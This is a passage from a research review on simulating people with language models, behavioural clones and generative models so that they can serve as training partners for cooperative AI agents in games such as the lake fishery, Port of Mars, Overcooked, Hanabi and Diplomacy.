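Averaging across profiles can also misrepresent how long games last. Suppose half the players always take and half always pass. In a quarter of games, two passers meet and play to the end. If both players instead follow the average policy, they take half the time at every turn, and only one game in 64 gets that far. The human figures for later turns come only from games in which both players had kept passing, whereas the models' averages weight every profile equally at every turn. To train an agent, it would be better to draw one profile per simulated person and keep it for the whole game.

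At nearly every turn, the models were less likely to take when the prompt gave a higher, more prosocial SVO score. The exception was the last turn of the zero-end game, where passing leaves both players with nothing. There, models with more prosocial profiles were slightly more likely to take.

The researchers also had the models complete the slider without a profile. GPT-5.4 scored as selfish when asked to choose for itself but as prosocial when asked to predict a participant's choice. Reversing the order of the nine options lowered the scores on average, even though the points on offer stayed the same. The models' own scores had no detectable relation to how they played the Centipede Games. The researchers conclude that the models can make choices that fit a given preference without having a stable preference of their own.

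That is enough for a training partner, since the designer supplies the preference. But the prompts also told the model either that it "must act accordingly" or that the participant would. These statements and the category label make the test easier than inferring behaviour from the six answers alone.

### Port of Mars

Slumbers and colleagues simulated a longer game, Port of Mars, in which five players are settlers sharing a habitat. The habitat's health starts at 100 and falls by 25 each round, and random events lower it further. Each player has ten blocks of time per round. Each block spent on repairs restores one point of health, and the rest go towards goals that earn the player points. If health reaches zero, everyone loses. Otherwise, the player with the most points wins.

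The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash played all five settlers, with SVO angles of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees. Players with higher angles made choices that favored the group more. The player at −15 degrees spent about 3 blocks a round on repairs and averaged 10 points, while the player at 60 degrees spent about 7 and averaged 4 points. Some cards give points but harm the habitat. The player at −15 degrees played them 60% of the times it could, and the player at 60 degrees did so 20% of the time.

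The habitat survived in 81% of the simulated games. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) reports a human experiment in which only 15 of 41 student groups (37%) survived. The simulated groups should have found it harder, because their SVO angles averaged 18 degrees and the human players' averaged about 30. SVO also had a weaker effect on people. Each extra degree was associated with 0.017 more blocks of repairs per round, after allowing for other influences. A difference of 75 degrees would therefore correspond to 1.3 more blocks per round, compared with 4 in the simulation.

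Slumbers and colleagues suggest that the model may be cooperative in a way that the SVO prompt can't fully override, or that the planning meeting before each round helped. Without the meeting, 71% of simulated groups still survived, although the human groups could chat throughout. The prompts may have contributed too. A single call to the model generated the whole meeting, using a prompt that included all five personalities. The prompt for choosing repairs also included sample answers, one of which was to spend eight blocks because the habitat was in poor health. Human players, by contrast, tended to invest less when health was very low, perhaps because their group had given up.

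A second test used short personas based on four cultural worldviews. Simulated players with the two community-minded personas spent 32 and 34 blocks on repairs, and those with the two individualist personas spent 13 and 17. Human players, sorted into the same four groups by a survey, spent similar amounts in every group, between 47.5 and 52.5 blocks. The simulation did reproduce the order in which the groups used the harmful cards.

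Because of these exaggerations, an agent trained with the simulated settlers could learn to leave the repairs to others, which would endanger the habitat if it joined a group like the students'.

### Attitude modulation

If a simulated population's attitudes don't match a survey, the designer can adjust them directly. Hou and colleagues did this in a simulation of vaccine hesitancy. Each week, 100 simulated people read news, government policy and one another's posts. They then assigned a probability to each of four answers about whether they would get vaccinated, from "definitely not" to "definitely". The first two answers count as hesitant.

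The researchers rescaled these probabilities with a method they call attitude modulation:

new probability of answer i = pᵢ^(1/T) / (sum of all four p^(1/T))

Here pᵢ is the probability the model stated and T is the temperature. T = 1 leaves the four probabilities unchanged, a higher T makes them more equal, and a lower T concentrates them on the most likely answer. For example, someone with probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.45 has a 20% chance of giving a hesitant answer at T = 1. This rises to 33% at T = 2 and falls to 6% at T = 0.5.

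Hou and colleagues tried six temperatures between 0.1 and 2 for each language model and kept the one that brought simulated vaccine hesitancy closest to the survey's 45%. Three models came within about one percentage point of that figure. Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o mini were more than 20 points away at every temperature, which the researchers attributed to a bias in favour of vaccines.

The formula can only partly correct such a bias. It never changes which answer is most likely, and even an extremely high temperature only makes the four answers equally likely, which gives 50% hesitancy. If everyone in the population started with the probabilities in the example, reaching 45% would take a temperature of about 7. Each answer would then have a probability between 0.23 and 0.28, so the population would match the survey because its members answered almost at random. When Hou and colleagues had GPT-4o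 judge whether attitudes fitted the personas, some models did poorly, and the researchers suspected that high temperatures were the cause.

The same formula could make the overconfident players in the Centipede Game less confident. A model that nearly always takes would play more like the random player, but the formula could not make it pass more often than it takes.

### Blinded and unblinded prompts

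Experimenters usually keep human participants blind by not telling them what the experiment varies. Gui and Toubia found that doing the same with language models can distort the results. When they raised the price of a product in the prompt and asked the model what the customer had paid last time, its answer rose too. The model had treated the price as a clue about the shop and the market. As a result, simulated demand first rose with price and then fell, while demand in a survey of about 1,000 people fell steadily.

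A similar problem arises with the lake. If a researcher sets the opening stock at 20 tons to see how people respond to scarcity, but the prompt doesn't explain that the researcher chose this amount, the model may infer that the other players are greedy. Its response would then reflect both the scarcity and the assumed greed of the other players.

Gui and Toubia used an unblinded prompt, which explains the experiment to the model. They told the model it was predicting the choice of a customer who saw one randomly drawn price and did not know about the others. This reduced the error for every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. But in the Centipede Games, the closest match came from an unblinded prompt in one version and a blinded prompt in the other. A designer would do well to test both kinds of prompt against human data and to vary the order of the options.

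### Drift during long interactions

A simulated person may also gradually stop acting on the profile. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study in which an older model, Llama 2, drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself.

Asking a simulated person about its attitudes may not reveal that its behaviour has changed. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play people with different degrees of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 18-turn conversations. On a 36-point questionnaire, the models playing people with strong symptoms described themselves almost identically at turns 6 and 18. But other language models, which rated only the conversation, scored their symptoms 3.5 points lower by the end.

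This is a problem for the check described in *SPASM* (2026), in which a separate copy of the model answers the same questions about the persona before each turn, to show whether its answers change. For players at the lake, a safer check would be whether those with generous profiles and those with selfish profiles still catch different amounts in the later months.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested ways to slow the fading in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, using newer models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Without correction, symptom ratings fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a 54-point scale. Repeating the whole persona slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a brief reminder slowed it by 22–27%. In the best method, a second model compared recent behaviour with the start of the conversation and wrote specific instructions, such as to show more of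 a faded symptom. This slowed the decline by 87%, though ratings still fell from 26.6 to 18.9. Waiting for signs of drift before repeating the persona worked no better than repeating it on a fixed schedule.

Neither ADHD study included conversations with real people, who might also show fewer symptoms as a conversation goes on. The best correction also held the model to its own early behaviour, which may not have been accurate. In games, a simpler precaution is to start each move from a fresh prompt with the full profile and a short summary, much as in Port of Mars. This avoids a long conversation, but the summary can still carry over earlier mistakes.

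## Learning a partner from records of human behaviour

Nobody had fitted the simulated settlers in Port of Mars to human play, and they exaggerated the effect of people's attitudes. A designer with records of people playing a game can fit a policy to those records directly. The basic method is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation.

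### Behavioural cloning

The clone is usually a neural network that takes in the situation and returns a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network to minimise:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

N is the number of recorded moves, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the clone assigns to the action aᵢ that the person took in situation sᵢ. A move the clone assigned a 70% probability adds 0.36 to the sum, and one it assigned 10% adds 2.30.

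Suppose the records contain 100 catches from a full lake: 70 of 10 tons, 20 of 15 tons and 10 of 50 tons. The loss is lowest when the clone gives these catches probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, so its catches vary as much as the group's did. But it also combines different people's behaviour into one policy. If all ten of the 50-ton catches came from one greedy player, a clone whose only input is the stock would take 50 tons from a full lake about one month in ten, which nobody in the records did.

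The loss also covers only the situations that people reached. Suppose a clone has a 2% chance each month of making a catch that no person would make, and that this puts the lake in a state missing from the records, so every later catch is wrong too. Over 12 months, the clone would get 1.5 catches wrong on average, compared with 0.24 if it always recovered at once. Over 24 months, it would get 5.2 wrong, or 3.6 times as many. When mistakes are rare, doubling the length of the game multiplies the errors by close to four, so they grow roughly with the square of the game's length.

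*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that no imitation method can avoid this growth without further assumptions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) found conditions under which cloning with the loss above avoids it. One condition is that the expert always makes the same move in the same situation, and people don't do that. A learning agent makes the problem worse because it explores. It may empty most of the lake in the second month, leaving the clone in a situation that no recorded player faced.

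More data would help, but it is often scarce. Much of the research on Overcooked relies on a set of human games that Carroll and colleagues released in 2019. The set has between 12 and 17 games for each of its five kitchens, according to Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. Zhang and colleagues kept some games for testing and trained their clones on the remaining 9 to 14 per kitchen. At about 1,200 steps a game, that is 11,000 to 17,000 steps per kitchen.

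### Letting the clone practise

One way to make a clone more robust is to let it practise in the game while penalising departures from human play. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) did this for Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* to build human proxies, which are programs that stand in for people when researchers test other agents. They had 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online community, far more data than there is for Overcooked.

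Even with this much data, the clones often failed. A Hanabi team that makes three mistakes scores zero, and the two three-player clones scored zero in 66% and 76% of games when they played with copies of themselves. Dizdarević and colleagues then trained them further through self-play, adding a penalty, called a human anchor, for moving away from the original clone's action probabilities. Zero scores fell to 0.2% and 0.3% of games, and the average score rose from 5–7 points to about 21 out of 25. Without the penalty, self-play produced policies that were weak, incompatible with people, or both.

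Practice can also replace human habits with more effective ones, so Dizdarević and colleagues checked the proxies in three ways:

- **Predicting human moves.** In two-player games that the clones had not trained on, each proxy's most likely action matched the person's 63% of the time. This was 3 points lower than the original clone for one proxy and 8 points lower for the other.
- **Playing with the clones.** Most mixed teams of proxies and clones scored well, but some games failed completely, especially when two clones joined one proxy.
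- **Comparing habits.** The researchers measured how much players knew about the cards they played and how often they gave a hint when they could. On scales from 0 to 1, every proxy was within 0.03 of the human average.

These checks suggest that practice made the proxies a little less like people. But the proxies began as copies of the clones, so playing well with the clones mainly shows that the proxies kept compatible conventions. The proxies could also match people's average rate of hinting while giving hints at different moments. Dizdarević and colleagues describe play with people as the ultimate test, but no person played with the proxies.

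Their results also show that the amount of data matters. They released only 1,858 of the two-player games, and agents trained as a best response to a clone of those games averaged 19.4 points with the proxies, less than the 21.0 scored by an agent trained without any human data. The best response to a clone of the full set scored 22.6, although this overstates its performance because the proxies were developed from clones of the same games.

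### Sampling new partners

Practice makes a clone sturdier, but it still leaves the designer with only a few partners. Liang and colleagues developed GAMMA, which generates new ones. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that train together. The encoder reads a recorded game and summarises how one player behaved in 16 numbers, called z. The decoder is a clone that receives z as an extra input, along with the player's history so far. Training minimises:

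loss = −Σ log p(aₜ | z, history) + β × KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is the cloning loss. In the second, q is the encoder's estimate of z, expressed as a range of likely values, and N(0, I) is a standard bell curve in each of the 16 dimensions. KL measures how far q is from N(0, I), and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps the players' styles close together, so a random draw from the bell curve is likely to produce a plausible player, often one whose style falls between those in the data. Nobody labels the 16 numbers, and they may mix skill, speed and preferred routes.

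To train an agent, GAMMA draws a new z at the start of each game and keeps it until the end. A greedy player at the lake would then stay greedy for all twelve months, which avoids the blending described above.

Because so few human games were available, Liang and colleagues first fitted the model to 100,000 games between simulated players. They then ran the human games through the encoder, averaged the values of z and generated new partners from values near that average. They also used the human games to adjust the decoder.

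Eighty people recruited online played one-minute games with the trained agents in two kitchens. The table shows the average scores for five of the nine agents.

| What the agent trained with | Onion soup only | Onion or tomato soup |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 76 | 64 |
| Generative model of that population | 81 | 88 |
| Clone of human players | 54 | 85 |
| Generative model of human players | 60 | 78 |
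| Generative model of the population, adapted to human games | 91 | 93 |

The adapted model produced the best agent in both kitchens, but in the tomato kitchen that agent's lead over the one trained with an ordinary clone could easily be chance (p = 0.43). A generative model fitted only to human games helped in one kitchen, but in the other its agent scored lower than the agent trained with the clone. A generative model also depends on the variety in its data. One simulated population never used tomatoes, so the partners generated from it didn't either, and the resulting agent scored only 35 in the tomato kitchen.

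It is still unclear whether human games are worth collecting for Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent entirely with simulated partners in many randomly generated kitchens. It scored higher with human participants than five other agents, but GAMMA was not among them. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) builds a partner model the way GAMMA does but fits it to games between 24 simulated policies.

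### One model for many experiments

Behavioural cloning normally involves training a new model for each game. The alternative is to fit one model to many experiments, in the hope that it will also work for games without any records. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built such a model, called Centaur. They wrote out the data from 160 psychology experiments as text, including 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people. They trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from the text before it. They computed the loss only on the words that recorded people's choices, so this was behavioural cloning with the situation described in words.

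Centaur's average loss on people who were not in the training data was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the person's actual choice. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in several experiments that were not in its training data.

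A model can predict people well and still behave unlike them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain this with a task in which a player chooses repeatedly between two options. One gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap halfway through. Suppose a person plays 100 rounds and switches once, shortly after the swap. A model that always predicts the previous choice would be right in 98 of the last 99 rounds. If the same model made the choices itself, it would never switch.

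Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on this task in both ways. It predicted choices better than Llama, but when it played by itself it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama adapted more convincingly. The comparison data for this task came from a simple learning model, but the other two tasks used human data. In one, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not. In the other, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur stuck with old rules and dropped correct ones more often than people did.

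Binz and colleagues had run Centaur by itself on the same exploration task and found that its average earnings were about the same as people's and that it scored similarly on a fitted measure of exploration. Namazova and colleagues instead looked at how often players chose the better option in each round. Centaur may therefore match people's overall results without matching how their choices change from round to round. In a more favourable example, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) uses Centaur to simulate 25 participants in each of a series of experiments, and reports that theories developed from simulated data can generalise to people.

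A training partner has to choose its moves without a real person's previous moves to go on. In the lake fishing game, a model given someone's first eleven catches may predict the twelfth well by assuming it will be about the same. Used as a partner, this model would make a first catch and keep repeating it, even as the other players emptied the lake. An agent trained with it would learn that partners never respond to overfishing.

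### Shortcuts and smaller models

Critics have also questioned what Centaur's predictions are based on. Some found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy without the task instructions, or with only a record of past choices. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained eight smaller models on Centaur's data and tested this in 27 experiments. Removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage over guessing by 16%. Hiding what people saw and the feedback they received made the models worse than guessing. This is good evidence that, on average, such models do more than continue a pattern of choices. But Oh and Gobet tested only the prediction of the next choice, so their result does not answer the objection about models playing by themselves.

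Smaller models could be useful in practice because an agent in training may need its partner to move billions of times. With suitable training settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the behaviour of held-out people in familiar experiments as well as Centaur did. Larger models did clearly better in 18 new experiments. Only three of the fourteen models that Oh and Gobet trained predicted behaviour in those experiments better than the best model without such training. A designer with an unusual game therefore can't assume that training on other experiments will help.

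### Adding a stated attitude

So far, these models have learned only from what people did. To include what people said, a designer can give the clone a person's attitude as an extra input. It then learns p(action | state, attitude), by minimising:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the stated attitude of the person who made move i, for example an answer about trust or an SVO angle. The designer no longer has to choose a weight such as w, because the records determine how much the attitude changes behaviour. For instance, SVO had only a weak effect on repairs in the human games of Port of Mars, so it should also have a weak effect in a clone fitted to those games.

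This method requires paired data, in which the same people answer the questions and play the game. The human experiments with Port of Mars and the Centipede Game collected both, but from only about 200 and 330 people respectively. Recording more moves per person doesn't make up for having so few people, because 200 people making 100 moves each would give the clone 20,000 moves to learn from but still only 200 people's attitudes.

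Driving research also has paired data. For *Shareable Driving Style Learning and Analysis with a Hierarchical Latent Model* (2023), participants drove a route and then answered questions about safety, risk-taking and sensation-seeking. *Modeling Player Personality Factors from In-Game Behavior and Affective Expression* (2023) has similar data from a role-playing game, but uses it in the opposite direction, to predict players' personalities from their actions.

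*MAVERIC* (2023) comes close to using a survey answer to steer a clone. It describes each driver's style with a set of learned numbers and links them to the driver's score on an aggression survey. Shifting the numbers by the equivalent of 15 survey points, up or down, made the simulated driver more or less aggressive. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, also give a driving model a style value as an input, but they infer it from comparisons between examples of driving. The value therefore describes how people drive, which may differ from how they say they drive.

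Knowing a person's attitude improves the clone's predictions less once it has seen them play. Suppose half of all players are restrained and ask for 10 tons in 80% of months, and the other half do so in 20%. Suppose 65% of people with a prosocial score are restrained, roughly in line with the reviews of SVO. Before the first month, the score raises the predicted chance of a 10-ton request from 50% to 59%. After one such request, the prediction is 68% without the score and 73% with it. After three, it is 79% with or without the score.

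The attitude may still help in situations that a player's past moves don't cover, such as the first time a neighbour overfishes. It also matters at the start of a simulated game, when there are no past moves. If the clone then relies heavily on its own earlier moves, the attitude's effect on the first catch can last all year.

The largest test so far found almost no benefit from personal information. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled data from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. They had language models predict each person's choices, and added whatever they knew about the person to the prompt, including age, education and questionnaire results. This changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. The prompts also contained each person's earlier choices, so the models may already have had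 most of the useful information.

That result doesn't rule out attitude-conditioned cloning. The models received the personal details only in the prompt and had not trained on examples that link such details to behaviour. Many of the experiments also covered subjects such as language or reasoning, where a social attitude would be irrelevant. But neither this dataset nor Centaur's follows the same person across experiments, as Oh and Gobet point out. A model trained on them can't learn whether someone who says they trust others and acts on it in one game will also act on it in another.

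## Starting, guiding and training an agent with simulated people

A designer can use a simulated person to train an agent in three ways. The agent can start as a copy of the simulated person, receive a penalty for behaving differently from it, or play with it as a partner. Researchers often combine these uses, but each has a different effect on what the agent learns.

### A starting point

An agent that starts as a clone of human players already makes sensible moves, so it doesn't have to discover them by chance. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) did this in *No Press Diplomacy* for the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of a map. Everyone moves at the same time, and in the no-press version they can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves. The researchers fitted a policy to more than 150,000 human games and used it to start an agent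 that then learned through self-play. Both the clone and the self-play agent beat popular rule-based programs.

Later training can erase what the agent learned from people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that the self-play agent became stronger among other self-play agents but did worse among agents that imitate people. They also found that starting a newer Diplomacy program from a clone improved its results against human-like players, but its policy still moved away from strategies that work with people.

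During self-play, the reward depends only on how well the agent does with copies of itself, so the copies can all give up a human habit together without losing points. At the lake, an agent could start as a copy of someone who takes 10 tons a month. If it then trained through self-play with its own catch as the reward, nothing would keep its catch at 10 tons.

### A human anchor

A human anchor keeps the human model involved throughout training. The agent maximises:

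expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π_human)

KL measures how far the agent's policy π is from the human model π_human. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the agent favours moves that people rarely make. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty.

For a single decision, this objective has an exact solution. If Q(a) is the reward the agent expects from action a, the best policy is:

π(a) ∝ π_human(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

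The symbol ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to one. Suppose people choose between two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the actions are worth 1 and 2. The agent takes the second action with probability 0.32 at λ = 10, 0.54 at λ = 1 and almost 1 at λ = 0.1. In a longer game, Q(a) also includes later rewards, which the agent has to estimate.

The agent never takes an action that has zero probability under the human model, however good the action is. An anchor fitted to a small set of records can therefore rule out good actions. Like the weight w in the SVO reward, λ has to change if the units of the reward change.

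Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed this kind of anchor for Diplomacy in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They also showed that a search method widely used in chess and Go has a similar effect when it starts from a clone. In chess, a clone of players rated 1900–1999 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding search with a moderate anchor raised this to 54.3%, but search with the weakest anchor lowered it to 52.4%. The gain was smaller for lower-rated players, which fits the idea that stronger players plan further ahead and that a clone misses some of this planning. In Diplomacy, the anchored policy predicted people's moves as accurately as the clone did and played much better. Some pursuit of reward can therefore make a simulated person more realistic.

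Bakhtin and colleagues used the anchor both to simulate people and to train an agent. Each simulated player draws its own λ. Players with a high λ keep to common human moves, while those with a low λ play closer to the best move available. The agent models the other players as this mixture but uses a low λ itself. Two versions of the agent played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one program and six anonymous people in each game. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. Diplomacy rewards outplaying others as well as cooperating with them, so the scores don't show how much of this success came from working well with people.

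*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the method to Hanabi. It simulates players of different skill by varying λ, then trains an agent to play with them while penalising departures from the clone. The penalty always uses the original clone. If the latest policy replaced the clone after every round, many small departures could add up to a large one. Dizdarević and colleagues later built their Hanabi proxies with a similar penalty.

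An anchor can also come from words instead of recorded games. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) uses written instructions to steer Hanabi agents towards either of two strategies that people commonly use. People coordinated much better with these agents when they knew the instructions. Chirra and colleagues gave a coding agent a written description of Hanabi conventions and used the program it wrote as an anchor for self-play. The program written by GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 with the proxies and 20.0 with a bot that follows the conventions. The agent anchored to this program scored 21.8 and 22.0 respectively.

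A designer could write a person's stated attitudes into such an instruction. The agent would then behave more like that person, but it wouldn't necessarily be a good partner for them. For example, someone who never cleans the river in Cleanup needs a partner who cleans it.

### A training partner

When the simulated people are partners, the agent learns a best response to them. If their attitudes come from a survey, the agent maximises:

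J(π) = Σ P(u) × R(π, π_u)

Here u is an attitude profile, P(u) is the share of the population with that profile, and π_u is the simulated partner built from it. R is the average reward the agent earns with that partner. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw one respondent's profile from the survey.
2. Build a partner from it, using a reward function, a prompted language model or a clone that takes attitudes as an input.
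3. Play a whole game with that partner.
4. Update the agent's policy and leave the partner's unchanged.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) that a partner with a fixed policy is effectively part of the environment, so the designer can use an ordinary single-agent algorithm. But the agent can't see which partner it is paired with, so it needs a memory of the game so far to work out whether, for example, its partner is generous.

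Because J is an average, an agent can score well and still fail badly with a rare kind of partner. An attitude that 2% of people share gets only 2% of the weight in J. Knott and colleagues looked for such failures in Overcooked with hand-designed tests, including one in which the partner stops moving and the agent has to take over. None of their trained agents scored above 65% on the full set of tests. Starting the training games from a wider range of situations improved the test scores but lowered the average reward, so a designer who looked only at the average reward would have rejected the change.

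The simulated population doesn't have to be exact. Suppose an agent can join a venture that pays 10 if its partner cooperates and nothing otherwise, or work alone for 4. If a share p of partners cooperate, the venture pays 10p on average, so joining is the better choice when p is above 40%. If 60% of real people cooperate, an agent trained with a population in which 45% or 90% cooperate still makes the right choice. An agent trained with a population in which 35% cooperate works alone and earns 4 instead of an average of 6.

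An error in the simulated cooperation rate therefore matters only if it puts the rate on the wrong side of 40%. Even then, the agent's loss depends on how far the real rate is from 40%. If 42% of real people cooperate and 38% of simulated people do, the agent makes the wrong choice but loses only 0.2 per game.

The same calculation gives the value of knowing a partner's attitude score. In the earlier example, half of all people are prosocial, and 65% of them cooperate, compared with 35% of the rest. An agent that can't tell them apart should always enter the venture, for an average of 5. An agent that knows each partner's score should work alone with the less prosocial half, which raises its average to 5.25. It would learn the same policy from a simulation that exaggerated the difference to 90% and 10%. But if working alone paid 3, the agent should enter the venture with everyone, and training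 in the exaggerated simulation would lead it to avoid the less prosocial half. A game with many decisions has many thresholds where the best choice changes, and a designer usually doesn't know where they are.

### Training with a cloned cook

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues ran the founding experiment on clones as training partners. They split the human games from each Overcooked kitchen in two and fitted a clone to each half. One clone was the training partner, and the other stood in for a person during testing. The agent began with self-play and gradually switched to playing with the clone. In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start let it do all the work.

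Agents trained only with themselves or with a small population of other learners did far worse with the stand-in than with agents of their own kind. They struggled to match even a clone used as the agent. An agent trained with a clone did better than they did, and one trained with the stand-in itself did better still, so the clone's inaccuracy as a training partner lowered performance.

Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a clone scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant after the researchers excluded 41 games that were broken or in which people made no real effort to cook. Some of these people apparently wanted to see how the agent would react if they got in its way. When those 41 games were counted, the lead over the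 self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

The advantage was also smaller with people than with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them. A clone can't do this, so an agent trained with one can't learn how to benefit from a partner who adapts.

Another possible explanation for the agent's success is that the clone behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, and so exposed the agent to more situations. If so, the clone's resemblance to people would matter less. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because training with a population of learners hadn't helped much. But they acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

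### Populations made without human data

Fictitious Co-Play tests that possibility by making varied partners without human data. The designer trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves copies of each early, midway and late in training. The early copies are clumsy and the late ones skilled, and agents from different runs follow different conventions. A new agent then trains with partners drawn from these copies, whose policies stay fixed.

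Maximum-entropy populations add a reward for being different. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, use a version of this bonus:

bonus = −log(average probability of the action across the population)

An action that the population takes half the time earns a bonus of 0.69, and one it takes 5% of the time earns 3.0. The bonus discourages the population from settling on one convention, but an unusual action may not be one a person would take.

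Zhang and colleagues used an extension of Fictitious Co-Play to train their agent in randomly generated kitchens. When paired with people, it scored higher than the five other agents tested, even though it had never seen the two test kitchens and four of the others had trained in them. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. But none of the six agents had trained with human data, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding a human model would have helped.

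Results in Hanabi suggest that training with varied partners is not enough when people share elaborate conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent with 144 partners, saved at four stages of each of 36 self-play runs. It averaged 14.0 points with their human proxies. An agent trained by plain self-play averaged 10.2, while one trained as the best response to a clone, itself trained on their small set of released games, scored well above both.

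These populations vary in skill and conventions, but their members all want the same thing. That variety may be enough in Overcooked and Hanabi, where the players share a single score and how much they care about each other matters little. At the lake, one player can gain at the others' expense, so a population without human data would need another source of variety, such as the SVO rewards described earlier.

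### Partners with human reaction limits

Simmons and colleagues considered giving simulated partners different preferences, such as a liking for risk or caution, but decided against it. They argued that rewards based on such preferences reflect the designer's own biases, and that reaction times are easier to measure than hidden preferences. A survey would partly answer the first objection, because the designer would no longer have to invent the preferences.

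Their game, published in October 2026, is a version of Lunar Lander in which one player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters. The simulated partners see the craft's state with a delay and take time to press a key, so they respond to events after roughly 140 to 190 milliseconds. They then need a short recovery before the next press. They also don't notice small changes in tilt and speed. Each of the 45 training partners has its own delays and sensitivity, drawn from ranges in research on human perception and movement.

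In a pilot study, 20 people played the game alone. They pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second on average, compared with 1.62 for the constrained partners and 6.12 for partners without the limits. Across 22 features of play, the statistical distance from people was 4.12 for the constrained partners and 7.41 for the unconstrained ones. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. The limits therefore made the partners more like people, though still easy to tell from them. People also varied more than the partners did in how long they fired the main engine.

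The more human-like partners did not produce a clearly better agent. The agent trained with constrained partners scored about the same as those from Fictitious Co-Play and another population method when paired with types of partner that none of them had trained with. These test partners were all programs, but Simmons and colleagues plan to test the agents with 100 people, which will show whether training with human reaction limits helps more than these scores suggest.

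### Coding agents

The coding agents of Chirra and colleagues, from November 2026, also use no human model. The language model has up to two hours to prepare a program, which then plays without the model's help. Across the study's six kitchens, programs from separate GPT-6 Astra sessions averaged 137 to 211 points when they played together, while agents from separate runs of Fictitious Co-Play averaged 1 to 46.

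The programs can watch their partner, signal a convention and change it if the partner does something else. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test its own policy against. Familiarity with the game doesn't seem to explain the results, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and its programs also worked well together in two new ones. Weaker language models produced less compatible programs.

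In Hanabi, Fable's programs scored 14.9 with the bot that follows human conventions, and 20.3 when Fable had read a description of those conventions. So even a very capable model benefited from what people had told each other about how to play. It may also benefit from being told people's attitudes. Even a capable model can't tell from the rules of the lake how many people will hold back, though it can work out from the rules of a kitchen that someone has to fetch the onions.

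### Partners with prompted personalities

Language models can also play partners with different personalities, either to test an agent or to train it. Sheng and Paleja tested their agent in Overcooked with GPT-5 mini, which they prompted to play an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic partner. The agreeable partner was meant to hand things over readily, the extraverted one to take the initiative and the neurotic one to wait cautiously. Their agent averaged 186.9 points with these partners, compared with 158.6 for GAMMA, 133.7 for a maximum-entropy population and 110.6 for Fictitious Co-Play.

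They then tested the best three agents with 30 people, some of whom played alone with the agent and some in pairs. For each team size, their own agent's lead over both rivals was significant in one of three kitchens. In those two cases, the agent trained with a maximum-entropy population scored higher than GAMMA, although GAMMA had scored higher on average with the simulated personalities. With only ten teams of each size, the reversal could be chance, but it is a reason not to rely on prompted personalities to rank agents.

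*CollabBench* (2026) also uses simulated personalities for training. The researchers assigned a low, medium or high level to each of the Big Five, the broad personality traits psychologists most often measure, and had several language models play games with the resulting personalities. They then grouped similar stretches of play, and a language model summarised each group as a profile of how such a player thinks and acts.

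To filter the profiles, the researchers had one language model play each profile and another check its consistency. The second model deducted points if the player's reasoning did not fit the personality or its actions did not fit the reasoning. Experts checked the profiles that scored highest. The researchers did not give real people a personality questionnaire or compare the simulated players with records of human play. They judged realism partly by whether the results made intuitive sense, for instance whether hesitant players did worse.

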